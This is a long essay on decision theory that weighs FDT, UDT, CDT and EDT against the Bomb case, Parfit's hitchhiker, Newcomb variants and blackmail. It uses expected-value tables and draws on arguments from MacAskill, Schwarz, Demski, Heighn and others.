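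With a $1,000 fine, Left is the better policy whenever ε is below 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, Left costs $10 in expectation and Right costs $99. CDT and EDT still recommend paying $100, since the agent can see that Left will cost it $1,000. So the theories disagree even when nobody's life is at stake. Replacing the fine with the bomb raises the accuracy that FDT requires from about 91% to 99.999%.

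### Doubting the story

All of this takes the story at face value. Let δ be the probability, before the agent looks, that the story is false and there is a bomb in Left whatever the agent would choose. Perhaps the predictor never existed, or she put bombs in all the boxes out of malice. The expected cost of a policy of taking Left becomes

δ × V + (1 − δ) × ε × V

while Right still costs about $100. If δ is 1 in 10,000, the first term is $1,000 and the second is still about $10⁻¹⁷. FDT and UDT now recommend Right. In general, they recommend Left only if δ and ε together come to less than about 1 in 100,000.

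The same arithmetic led to pragmatic FDT's very cautious recommendation in Bomb, except that here δ also covers lies and misunderstandings. Unless δ is tiny, it makes no practical difference whether the predictor's error rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion trillion.

It is hard to see how anyone could get δ low enough. Observing even 10²⁴ predictions would require testing eight billion people once a second for about four million years. The 1 in 100,000 threshold is less demanding but still hard to meet. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a failure after n successes in a row at 1 / (n + 2), so the predictor would need to make about 100,000 correct predictions in a row, all in cases like this one.

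Several readers reach the same conclusion without calculating. One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* says no evidence would convince him of a 10⁻²⁴ error rate, so he would take Right. He adds that whoever designed the experiment is obviously a sadist and may have put a bomb in Right as well. That worry gives him no reason to prefer Left, because a bomb in both boxes kills him under either policy. Another says he would trust the sight of a bomb over what he had been told about a long-dead predictor.

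A follower of UDT can't use this last argument. Suppose that δ is one in a billion. A policy of taking Left has an expected cost of one cent, so UDT recommends it. Suppose an agent with that policy then sees a bomb. There was a 10⁻⁹ chance of this happening because the story was false and a 10⁻²⁴ chance of it happening because the predictor made a mistake, so the first explanation is 10¹⁵ times as likely. If the agent updated on what it saw, it would be practically certain that the bomb had been there regardless of its policy. UDT still recommends Left, because it scores policies by the probabilities from before the agent saw the bomb, when δ was only one in a billion.

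FDT gives the same answer, because it doesn't update on the bomb either. An agent that takes Right because the bomb makes the story unbelievable is updating on its observation, as CDT and EDT do. FDT and UDT count only the doubt the agent had before seeing the bomb. The story is so strange that this doubt would probably be well above 1 in 100,000, so both theories would recommend Right to almost anyone who found themselves in such a room. MacAskill can reply that his case sets δ to zero, and then both theories still recommend Left.

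### If no sum of money equals a life

Some people will refuse to put a price on survival. One way to express this is to make V infinite. Then ε × V is infinite for any ε above zero, and FDT and UDT recommend Right. Heighn accepts this and says the answer depends on how the agent values its life.

An infinite V works only in the thought experiment, where taking Right carries no risk. In real life, every option carries some chance of death. Crossing a road to collect $100 has an infinite expected loss, and so does staying at home, where the roof might fall in. CDT, EDT and FDT can then no longer rank the options. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out such cases by requiring utilities that keep every expected value finite.

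An infinite V also conflicts with Continuity, a standard assumption behind expected utility. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) lists it as one of four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy to be represented by a utility function. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. In Bomb, let A be living and keeping the $100, B living and paying the $100, and C burning to death. Continuity then requires some risk of death such that the agent would be indifferent between running it and paying $100. With V at $10 million, that risk is about 1 in 100,000. If the agent values its life infinitely, no such risk exists.

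Topper says that an agent that breaks any of the axioms will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. That seems too strong for Continuity. An extremely cautious agent might always prefer the lower probability of death and use money only to break ties. This agent violates Continuity, but its preferences are complete and consistent, and no cycle of trades can leave it worse off.

Giving survival this absolute priority works better than making V infinite, because the agent can still prefer a 1% risk of death to a 2% risk. In Bomb, the policy of taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death and the policy of taking Right carries none, so FDT with absolute priority recommends Right. But the agent would also give up everything it owned to reduce its risk of death by 10⁻²⁴. Since two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, money would hardly ever affect its choices.

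Moral philosophers have a similar problem with duties that nothing is supposed to outweigh. As Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory*, if some amount of ordinary value can outweigh a small risk of violating such a duty, a larger amount should be able to outweigh a larger risk. Barrington proposes Filtered Maximization, which first discards the acts that score too low on expected "duty value" and then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value.

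An agent could apply a similar rule to survival, discarding every policy with more than a one in a million risk of death and then choosing the cheapest of the rest. But a risk of 10⁻²⁴ is far below that limit, so the agent would again take Left. Any limit low enough to exclude Left would also exclude almost everything people do.

A finite V can also be large enough to reverse the answer. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas use "Recklessness" for the claim that any sure payoff is worse than a tiny chance of some large enough finite payoff. The equivalent claim about losses is that for any fee and any error rate above zero, some finite loss is bad enough to make the fee worth paying. If the bomb would destroy something worth 10²⁰ lives at $10 million each, a policy of taking Left would cost $1,000 in expectation, and FDT would recommend Right. An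 agent whose losses are capped below $10²⁶ would still take Left.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Bomb, FDT recommends a policy that saves a little money but carries a tiny risk of death. In Parfit's hitchhiker, it recommends paying the driver $1,000 after reaching the city. This policy costs a little money but makes death much less likely, because the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent would pay.

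| What the agent would do in the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | It gets the lift and pays $1,000 | She leaves it to die: $10,000,000 | $990 + $100,000 = $100,990 |
| Refuse | She leaves it to die: $10,000,000 | It gets the lift for nothing: $0 | $9,900,000 |

FDT and UDT recommend paying. With these figures they would do so for any fare up to about $9.9 million.

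An agent following CDT or EDT would refuse to pay once it was safe in the city, and the driver can usually predict this. Out of 100 such agents, about 99 die and one is rescued without paying. Out of 100 agents that would pay, about 99 survive and pay $1,000, and one dies because the driver misjudged it.

Among the people who reach the city, however, every refuser is $1,000 better off than every payer. Schwarz argues that which theory does better depends on which agents are compared. Among agents facing the same decision, the CDT agent does better. The FDT agent does better only when the comparison also covers which decisions each kind of agent gets to face, since most CDT agents in the hitchhiker case never get to decide whether to pay the fare.

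The case for paying also requires much less confidence in the story than the case for taking Left. Suppose the agent suspects that the driver can't read it at all and picks up everyone she meets. If that is true, a policy of paying wastes $1,000. Paying is still the better policy as long as there is at least about a 1 in 9,800 chance (roughly 0.01%) that the driver is as perceptive as the story describes. In Bomb, the agent must be more than 99.999% sure of the story for taking Left to be the better policy.

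### The same structure without the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the hitchhiker case as equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In both, someone provides a large benefit only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 once it sees that the benefit is there. The cases differ slightly because an agent that finds box B empty can still take the $1,000 in box A, while an agent left in the desert gets nothing.

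| What the agent would do on seeing both boxes full | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Box B is empty and it takes $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Box B is empty and it takes $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An EDT agent would pay up to $979,000 not to see into box B. If it can't see inside, it will take only box B and expect $990,000. If it can, it will take both boxes even when box B is full, and expect $11,000.

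Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the box story draws attention to money left on the table, while the hitchhiker story draws attention to someone dying in the desert. They also note that refusing to pay the driver means betraying a person who has just saved the agent's life, which arouses moral feelings that a predictor with boxes doesn't. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little trust. Defenders of FDT should therefore be wary of using the hitchhiker case as evidence too, since some of its appeal may come from gratitude.

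### Bomb and the hitchhiker together

| | Bomb | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows when it acts | There is a bomb in Left | It is safe in the city | The million is in box B |
| CDT and EDT recommend | Right | Refusing to pay | Taking both boxes |
| Expected result for such an agent | Loses $100 | Loses $9,900,000 | Gains $11,000 |
| FDT and UDT recommend | Left | Paying | Leaving the $1,000 |
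| Expected result for such an agent | Loses $10⁻¹⁷ | Loses $100,990 | Gains $990,010 |
| Accuracy needed for FDT and UDT to recommend this | Above 99.999% | Above 50.0025% | Above 50.025% |

The table's expected results use the probabilities from before the prediction, a comparison that favours FDT and UDT. After the observation, an agent following CDT or EDT is better off in every column, by $10 million in Bomb and $1,000 in the other two.

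Neither way of choosing is safer in every case. An agent that follows CDT or EDT never chooses an option that it can see will kill it, but the driver will probably leave it in the desert. An agent that follows FDT usually gets out of the desert, but if the predictor in Bomb wrongly predicts its choice, the agent dies to save $100.

The bottom row shows why the two cases feel so different. The hitchhiker's policy risks $1,000 for a much better chance of living, so a driver who predicts only slightly better than a coin toss is accurate enough. In Bomb, the policy risks the agent's life for $100, and hardly any real predictor could be accurate enough to justify that risk.

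MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs gives the same verdict in both cases. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows what each act will bring, and refusing to pay brings the most. Several commenters on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* point out that anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected the principle, and so can't use it to show that FDT is wrong about Bomb. Someone who pays the driver because they think it is always right to follow the best policy must also take Left when the story is certain and V is finite and of ordinary size.

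Heighn put the two cases to a reader who thought that taking Left was absurd. The reader said he would pay the driver and saw no inconsistency, because the driver had saved his life and was asking for much less in return, while the predictor in Bomb was asking for his life and had given him nothing. This is a reason to treat the cases differently, but it rests on fairness or gratitude. If the agent values keeping its word or repaying a benefactor at more than $1,000, CDT and EDT also recommend paying, and the case no longer divides the theories.

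FDT can recommend both paying the driver and paying the $100 to take Right in Bomb if the agent either gives survival absolute priority or has a 1 in 10,000 doubt about each story. Absolute priority for survival gives both answers because paying the driver cuts the risk of death from 99% to 1% and taking Right cuts it from 10⁻²⁴ to zero. With the doubt, if the worry in the hitchhiker case is that the driver would have given the agent a lift anyway, a policy of paying is still about $9.8 million better than a policy of refusing. In Bomb, a 1 in 10,000 doubt adds $1,000 to the expected cost of taking Left, which is more than the $100 for taking Right.

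## Whether taking the bomb can be rational

If the story in Bomb is certain and the agent's life has an ordinary finite value, FDT recommends taking Left. Whether this counts against FDT depends on four statements, each of which looks plausible by itself:

- Known Outcomes: the agent in front of the boxes knows that Left will kill it and that Right will cost it $100.
- Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that knows what each act would bring should take the act with the best result.
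- Best Policy: before the prediction, the best policy was to take Left on seeing a bomb.
- Follow-Through: if a policy was best before an observation, it is rational to do what the policy prescribes after the observation.

Known Outcomes and Guaranteed Payoffs imply that the agent should take Right, but Best Policy and Follow-Through imply that it should take Left, so at least one of the four must be false. Best Policy follows from the arithmetic if V is finite and the predictor is accurate enough, so the disagreement is mostly about the other three. MacAskill and Schwarz have to reject Follow-Through. Most defenders of FDT reject Guaranteed Payoffs, and a few reject Known Outcomes.

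### The case for Guaranteed Payoffs

Expected utility is a method for choosing under uncertainty. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that an agent with no relevant uncertainty doesn't need the method, because it can compare the results directly. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he finds FDT's answer in Bomb much harder to believe than the worst advice anyone has attributed to CDT or EDT.

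MacAskill gives two answers to the objection that no sensible agent is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. The first is that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever belongs to its evidence. The second is that a similar principle would cover near-certainty anyway, and this is enough for Bomb. Suppose the agent allows that it may be hallucinating, and let r be the probability, after looking, that the bomb is real. Taking Left then has an expected cost of r × $10,000,000, so Right is better whenever r is above 1 in 100,000. Left is better only if the agent is more than 99.999% sure that it is hallucinating.

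Heighn accepts Guaranteed Payoffs but applies it earlier. In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate 1*, he argues that the agent decides twice, first in the predictor's head and then in front of the boxes, and that the principle should govern the first decision. At that stage, choosing Left practically guarantees that the agent lives and pays nothing. MacAskill allows near-certainty himself, so he can't object to "practically", but he can object to the timing, because the agent at the boxes already knows how the first decision turned out and is asking what to do now.

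Schwarz reaches MacAskill's conclusion from the more general claim that how an agent came to be in a situation usually has no bearing on what it should do there. He was writing about transparent boxes and blackmail, and called FDT's recommendations "insane". An agent that already faces a threat can't choose not to have been threatened, and by the same reasoning an agent that sees a bomb can't choose an empty box. Schwarz admits that this objection has little force for anyone who doesn't already share his view, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

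### Judging from before the observation

Demski rejects Guaranteed Payoffs. He holds that the relevant expected value is calculated from the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has observed anything. He would accept a version of the principle for agents that were never uncertain, but Bomb can't be such a case because its description includes an error rate. If the predictor never erred, an agent that takes Left would never encounter a bomb, and the question would be about a situation that agent could never face.

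He compares an agent that complains about the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet was still a good one, even though the gambler now knows he lost. Critics can answer that the gambler has already lost his stake, whereas the agent is still alive and can stay alive by paying $100. Demski's side replies that those odds were only ever available to agents that would take the bomb even after seeing it. An agent that would back out was almost certain to pay $100 from the start.

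MacAskill thinks that judging by earlier probabilities leads to absurd results even in ordinary cases. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, the avocado sandwich has the higher expected value, but you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answers that you are judging policies, and a policy can respond to what you learn. Even by the earlier probabilities, "choose whichever you turn out to like" beats "choose avocado regardless". Following the best policy and updating on the evidence usually lead to the same act. They lead to different acts in Bomb because the agent's response to a bomb affects how likely it is to find one.

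Demski's rule is that a decision problem must include how an agent comes to face it, so there are earlier probabilities to judge by. But Schwarz could accept the rule and still hold that this history is irrelevant to the choice.

Demski also makes a more technical comparison, to a one-player game drawn as a tree. The player chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. A strategy lists a move for every point where the player might have to choose, and the best strategy has the highest expected payoff from the start of the game. Game theorists often also require subgame-optimality, which means that the strategy must be the best one from each later point onwards. UDT drops this requirement, while CDT's recommendation in Bomb corresponds to keeping it. Without the requirement, the best strategy may include a losing move at a point the player almost never reaches.

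In most one-player games, however, the requirement makes no difference. If a strategy includes a losing move at a point the player might reach, she can improve the whole strategy by changing that one move. Bomb is unusual because the same move occurs twice. The simulated agent moves first, and its choice almost always determines whether the real agent finds a bomb. If the player can't tell the two points apart, her strategy must contain a single move for both. Changing Left to Right to save the real agent also changes the simulation's choice, which makes a bomb almost certain.

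The comparison supports Left only if the simulated and real moves are a single choice. If the agent knows it is the real one, they are separate choices on an ordinary game tree, and its best strategy is to choose Left in the simulation and Right in reality. If the predictor studies the agent's brain without simulating anyone, the agent makes no earlier move to include in the tree. The tree would then need a chance event whose probabilities depend on the agent's strategy, which ordinary game trees don't allow.

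The July 2026 defence that proposed pragmatic FDT avoids this by treating the predictor as a second player. She responds to what she expects the agent to do, much as someone dividing money offers a fairer split if she expects the other person to reject a greedy one. Taking Left then follows from a policy that harms the agent here but benefits the agent almost everywhere else. The defence includes the caveat that this doesn't settle whether taking Left is rational. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether to honour a commitment once it is no longer beneficial.

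### A policy with a price that everyone pays

Demski's gambler has extraordinarily bad luck, but a case from Bentham's Bulldog, who restarted the debate in June 2026, involves no such luck. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. If she predicts that you would, she wakes you. Otherwise, you stay asleep. Waking is very good for you. You have now been awake for thirty years. Should you cut off your leg?

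FDT recommends cutting off the leg. Out of 1,000 people who would do so, about 999 wake and later lose a leg, and one never wakes. Out of 1,000 who would refuse, about 999 never wake, and one wakes and keeps both legs. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it makes no sense to mutilate yourself to make waking more likely when you are already awake.

Almost everybody who wakes in this case has to cut off a leg, whereas almost nobody with a policy of taking Left in Bomb ever has to burn. A defender of FDT therefore can't dismiss the awful outcome here as a one-in-a-trillion-trillion accident. But the benefit of the policy is also worth far more than $100. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent gives up a leg instead of money and has nobody to thank or repay. Someone who would pay the driver because Follow-Through is true should also cut off the leg, provided that waking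 is worth more than the leg. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg probably has a reason for paying other than Follow-Through.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

Some defenders of FDT reject Known Outcomes instead. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, MacAskill is wrong to claim that an FDT agent takes Left knowing for certain that it will burn. The simulated agent sees everything relevant that the real one sees, so the agent can't know which of the two it is. If it is the simulation, taking Left leads to an empty box and no fee.

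The post supports this with a thought experiment called Identical Rooms. Omega, a predictor often used in these examples, tosses a fair coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms according to the result. When you wake, you can take or leave a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box has an expected value of $4,950, so you should take it. The post dismisses the question of whether you should take it if the coin landed tails, because you can't know that it did. On this view, critics of FDT make the same mistake when they ask what to do given that the bomb is real.

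Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers. The first is to stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so an agent that is conscious knows it is real. The second is that decision theory usually assumes a self-interested agent, so a simulated agent wouldn't care what happened to anyone outside the simulation.

One participant in the 2026 discussion replied that if the agent can tell that it is conscious and the simulation isn't, this difference affects its decisions, so the simulation is no longer a good predictor. That doesn't follow, because an unconscious simulation could still produce the sentence "I am conscious, so I must be real" and then choose Right. The real agent would produce the same sentence and also choose Right, so the prediction would be correct.

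A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* proposes a better test, in which the predictor deduces what the agent will do by carefully analysing its brain, without simulating anybody. The commenter expects FDT to still recommend Left. But the agent now has no particular reason to suspect that it is a simulation. The commenter therefore finds it obvious that Right is better, unless the agent thinks the predictor almost certainly ran a simulation after all.

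Defenders could reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious. This is speculative, and FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on it. When another reader asked whether FDT needs the possibility of being simulated to justify its answer, a commenter replied that it doesn't.

The simulation argument can't explain why Left is rational according to FDT. If the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, Known Outcomes is false, Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, and even CDT can recommend Left to an agent that cares about its real counterpart. If the predictor simulated nobody, Known Outcomes is true and FDT still recommends Left. In that case, FDT's defenders have to reject Guaranteed Payoffs itself.

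A stranger version of the argument appears in a reply to Schwarz on LessWrong. In this version, the agent's decision determines whether the agent is real or merely hypothetical, because an agent that defies the prediction is probably in a situation that never came about. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He understood the idea, but not why it should matter to a rational choice.

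### Caring only about this copy

Wei Dai's purely selfish agent has reason to take Right, since the choice matters to the agent only if the agent is real. In his comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he concludes that one version of the Bomb argument works, at least if the theory is meant for humans, who may care only about the copy of themselves making the choice.

UDT can't represent these values, which philosophers call indexical because they depend on who and where the agent is. A UDT agent assigns utility to complete histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks one of the people in it as "me". The agent can value some copies more than others, but those weights must stay fixed whatever it later observes, so it can't start caring only about one copy when it learns that it is that copy.

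One participant in the 2026 discussion gave a simpler example. Someone is about to make a copy of you. Afterwards, one copy will choose between eating one scoop of ice cream and giving two scoops to the other copy. Beforehand, you don't know which copy you will be, so you want the chooser to give the two scoops away. But if you turn out to be the chooser and care only about yourself, you will take the single scoop.

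Another commenter replied to Wei Dai that the selfish person in Bomb would have wanted to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes, so the appeal of Right only reflects a failure to make a useful commitment. Wei Dai agreed, but pointed out that the person can answer, "no binding commitment was in fact made", and take Right. He said he didn't know how to reply to that without showing that such selfish values are wrong. The other commenter agreed that Right would then be rational.

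That commenter also suggested that the person could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who failed to commit and then saw a bomb. UDT would then recommend Right. Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with the reasoning, but said that anyone who did this would no longer be selfish in the ordinary way. They would have permanently adopted odd values and might reasonably want to think for much longer first.

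During the 2023 debate, a commenter on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* proposed that the disagreement about Bomb is entirely about preferences. On this view, people who favour Left care equally about all their copies, while people who favour Right care only about the copy they are, and the rest is an argument about the word "rational". Wei Dai thought this was partly right, but that a substantive problem remains because an agent that could rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove both CDT and its indexical values. He therefore found "just use CDT" an unsatisfying answer.

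Heighn disagreed entirely, arguing that a decision theory doesn't by itself determine what an agent values. In a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, an FDT agent that doesn't care about its twin still cooperates, because the twin will make the same choice and both cooperating gives the agent a shorter sentence than both defecting. The commenter replied that the claim was only about cases like Bomb and transparent boxes, where one copy makes itself worse off for the sake of the others.

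Selfish values explain why many people want to take Right, but they can't be the whole explanation. If the predictor only studied the agent's brain, there are no other copies of the agent, so taking Left would benefit the agent only in histories that didn't happen. Someone could care about every person who exists and still see no reason to burn to death to save $100 in such a history.

### "FDT gets the most utility"

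The main argument for Follow-Through is that agents who act on it end up better off. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine choosing a decision theory for a beloved daughter. They say everyone would be glad to hear that she followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. It would be odd if parents hid the correct theory of rationality from their children.

The claim can't be true in every possible world. MacAskill points out that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope their child followed any other theory. Bentham's Bulldog adds that in the actual world, academic philosophers would think him silly for adopting FDT, which would make him sad. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such examples by limiting the claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma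 at hand.

Schwarz tests this limit with a case called Procreation. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, your father would probably not have had you, so FDT recommends that you have them. A CDT agent in the same position would have no children and be happy.

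In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate 1*, Heighn objects that the case punishes FDT agents for their theory, since the father follows FDT whatever theory the child follows. He proposes a fair version in which parent and child always share a theory. In that version, FDT agents exist because their parents choose to have children, while CDT agents are never born because their parents choose not to.

His opponent, omnizoid (another name used by Bentham's Bulldog), replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nobody is punishing FDT agents in the original case. They could follow CDT and stay childless, but they suffer because they try to make their own birth more likely after it has happened. In omnizoid's view, Heighn's fair version shows only that being irrational is sometimes beneficial.

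In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz offers a cleaner example, Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same as in the original problem, but the opaque one contains the million only if the predictor found that you would two-box in the original. Everyone takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000 if they would have two-boxed in the original, or $1,000 if they would have one-boxed. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than Newcomb's problem, since each predictor rewards people for a disposition.

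*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, responds that the predictor in Newcomb's Revenge has to simulate you facing Newcomb's original problem. If the simulated FDT agent knows that it may be part of Newcomb's Revenge, it will two-box, and the real agent will collect $1,001,000. To make FDT fail, the predictor must deceive the simulated agent. But once a problem can include deception, any theory can win. One problem even rewards "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends.

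The post also describes a mirror image of Newcomb's Revenge, called Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to people who would one-box in the original. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge, with a deceived simulation | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology, with a deceived simulation | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

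If Revenge and Apology are equally likely, they cancel out, and FDT does better overall because of its advantage in Newcomb's problem. But this depends on which problems we pair. Schwarz treats Revenge as the mirror image of Newcomb's problem. If those two are equally likely and we leave out Apology, the CDT agent comes out $1,000 ahead in total. A one-boxing disposition gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in Revenge, so it does better on average only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely.

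Which of these cases people are more likely to meet is an empirical question. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that something like Newcomb's problem happens whenever one person decides whether to trust another, while demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. Schwarz replies that this may hold for agents who care only about money or time in prison, but that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. As in the hitchhiker case, such values can make CDT recommend the same choice as FDT.

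Schwarz's original review raises a deeper problem with the word "fair", which is that whether a case counts as fair depends on how we define an outcome's dependence on the agent's behaviour. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do best. If causal dependence is required, even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. FDT does best under a definition designed for FDT. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* says more bluntly that every decision theory is the best according to itself.

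Demski concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defined fairness. He would replace their claim with a precise one, that UDT's recommendations have the highest expected utility by the probabilities that define the problem. In a one-player game tree, an outcome can depend only on moves and chance, so no one can be rewarded merely for holding a theory. The new claim is clear, but it no longer supports Follow-Through, because anyone who rejects Follow-Through will also reject judging recommendations by the probabilities that define the problem.

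### A standard for acts or a procedure to follow

MacAskill suspects that FDT and its rivals are theories of different things. He distinguishes a standard of right action, which determines whether an act was correct, from a decision procedure, which an agent should follow when choosing. In chess, for example, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing out her queen too early. CDT and EDT are standards of right action, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be recommending a decision procedure when they praise FDT for what its followers earn over a lifetime.

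If so, FDT would have to be compared with many procedures besides CDT and EDT. The best procedure for a human is probably a large collection of rough habits that suit the person's circumstances, since nobody could carry out the calculations that the three theories require from moment to moment.

Demski replies by judging the output that the agent's algorithm gives for one particular set of inputs, rather than the whole procedure. The agent's limited ability to calculate then matters much less. For the inputs "a bomb in Left and a note", the best output is Left. He also notes that CDT and EDT agents, if they could choose a procedure for later problems, would often choose FDT over their own theory, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. He takes this as a sign that FDT is coherent in a way its rivals aren't, in that its best procedure follows the best policies and those policies prescribe the best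 acts.

Critics don't think it counts against a decision theory that it recommends adopting a different one. MacAskill observes that learning utilitarianism is true may lead someone to do less good, for example by making them seem manipulative, but that this doesn't show that utilitarianism is false. Similarly, if people are paid to believe that the Earth is flat, the payment gives them a reason to acquire the belief but isn't evidence for it.

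A reader of *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* lost patience with the distinction between rational acts and the best kind of agent, and suggested dropping the word "rational". The reader argued that FDT clearly wins if it makes you better off on average and CDT only lets you call yourself rational. But that average includes people who never saw a bomb, and an agent that has seen one already knows that CDT will make it better off from then on. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the last post omnizoid planned to write in the 2023 debate, lists four remaining disagreements with Heighn. Omnizoid put this distinction first and told readers who wanted only the core of the dispute to stop there.

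### Three compromises

MacAskill's own proposal, global CDT, applies the causal standard to everything an agent might want to assess, including acts, dispositions, rules and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperative character is the right one to have, because other people can often tell what someone is like and treat them accordingly. On this view, the right act in Bomb is to take Right, even if it would have been useful to be the kind of agent that takes Left. MacAskill sees no contradiction in calling the act of taking Left irrational and the disposition behind it rational to have, because the act and the disposition are different things.

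Global CDT keeps Guaranteed Payoffs and rejects Follow-Through. Demski objects that global CDT can also assess "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". If changing that output would also change what the predictor's copy of the algorithm does, the best output is Left. Global CDT would then recommend Right as an act and Left as an output, although the agent can take only one box. MacAskill can reply that an agent at the boxes is choosing an act, but he then needs a reason to prioritize acts over everything else that global CDT assesses.

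The cohesive decision theory that Christopher Meacham considered in 2010 takes the opposite approach. It starts from the idea of binding, which Schwarz takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. An agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton that carries out its plan without deciding anything. Schwarz has some sympathy with the view that an ideally rational agent would have this ability. Such an agent could bind itself to one-boxing if it knew Newcomb's problem was coming.

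Meacham's theory recommends whatever the agent would have bound itself to do, whether or not it had the chance. In Bomb, the theory counts taking Left as rational, so it rejects Guaranteed Payoffs, as FDT does. Schwarz places it in the same family as FDT and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, and uses Newcomb's Revenge to object to all of them. He argues that nobody can say which dispositions it would be good to have bound oneself to without knowing which predictors exist.

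Commitment theory, proposed in July 2026 during the exchange that Bentham's Bulldog began, is an attempt to keep FDT's behaviour without the claim that this behaviour is rational. It extends the uncontroversial advice to bind oneself before meeting a predictor into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It would leave the question of which choices are rational to decision theory and study how to make one's future self act irrationally when that is useful.

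To show how this would feel, the proposal describes an agent in a version of Bomb who panics, weeps and reaches for the safe box, but can't bring himself to take it. He thinks taking Left makes no sense, but he takes it out of loyalty to his past self, and dies. On this account, Guaranteed Payoffs is true, the agent acts irrationally, and MacAskill and FDT's defenders no longer contradict each other.

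Even if someone could keep such a commitment, commitment theory does not cover an agent that never made one. Wei Dai's selfish person, who sees the bomb and notes that they never made a promise, can still take Right.

The proposal treats making the great commitment as obviously good. CDT supports making it before a prediction, because the commitment would cause the predictor to expect something different. But the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If she made her prediction before the agent committed itself, committing can't cause the box to be empty, and CDT gives the agent no reason to do it. Commitment theory's answer is that nobody has yet predicted humans closely enough for this to matter. That may be true of humans, but the predictor in Bomb has already predicted the agent almost perfectly. If the agent hadn't committed itself by then, it would need FDT, or something like it, to justify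 committing itself now.

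## Threats backed by a severe penalty

Unlike the predictor in Bomb, who has no stake in what the agent does, a blackmailer wants money and predicts people's choices to decide whom to threaten. If he doesn't threaten people who would refuse, a policy of refusing protects the agent. But he has reasons to mislead people about how he picks his victims.

### When refusing is the better policy

Suppose a criminal gang can lock a company's data and demand $1 million to restore it. Losing the data would cost the company $50 million. The gang attacks only companies it expects will pay, and ε is the probability that it is wrong about a given company.

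The gang attacks a company that would refuse only by mistake, so a policy of refusing has an expected cost of ε × $50 million. It attacks a company that would pay unless it makes a mistake, so a policy of paying has an expected cost of (1 − ε) × $1 million. With D for the demand and L for the loss, refusing is better when

ε × L < (1 − ε) × D

which means that ε must be below D / (D + L). Here that is 1/51, or just under 2%. The formula is the one for Bomb, with the ransom in place of the $100 fee.

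| Error rate | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | FDT and UDT recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $999,000 | Refusing |
| 1% | $500,000 | $990,000 | Refusing |
| 2% | $1,000,000 | $980,000 | Paying, narrowly |
| 10% | $5,000,000 | $900,000 | Paying |

CDT and EDT recommend paying in every row, because a company under attack can only choose between losing $1 million and losing $50 million.

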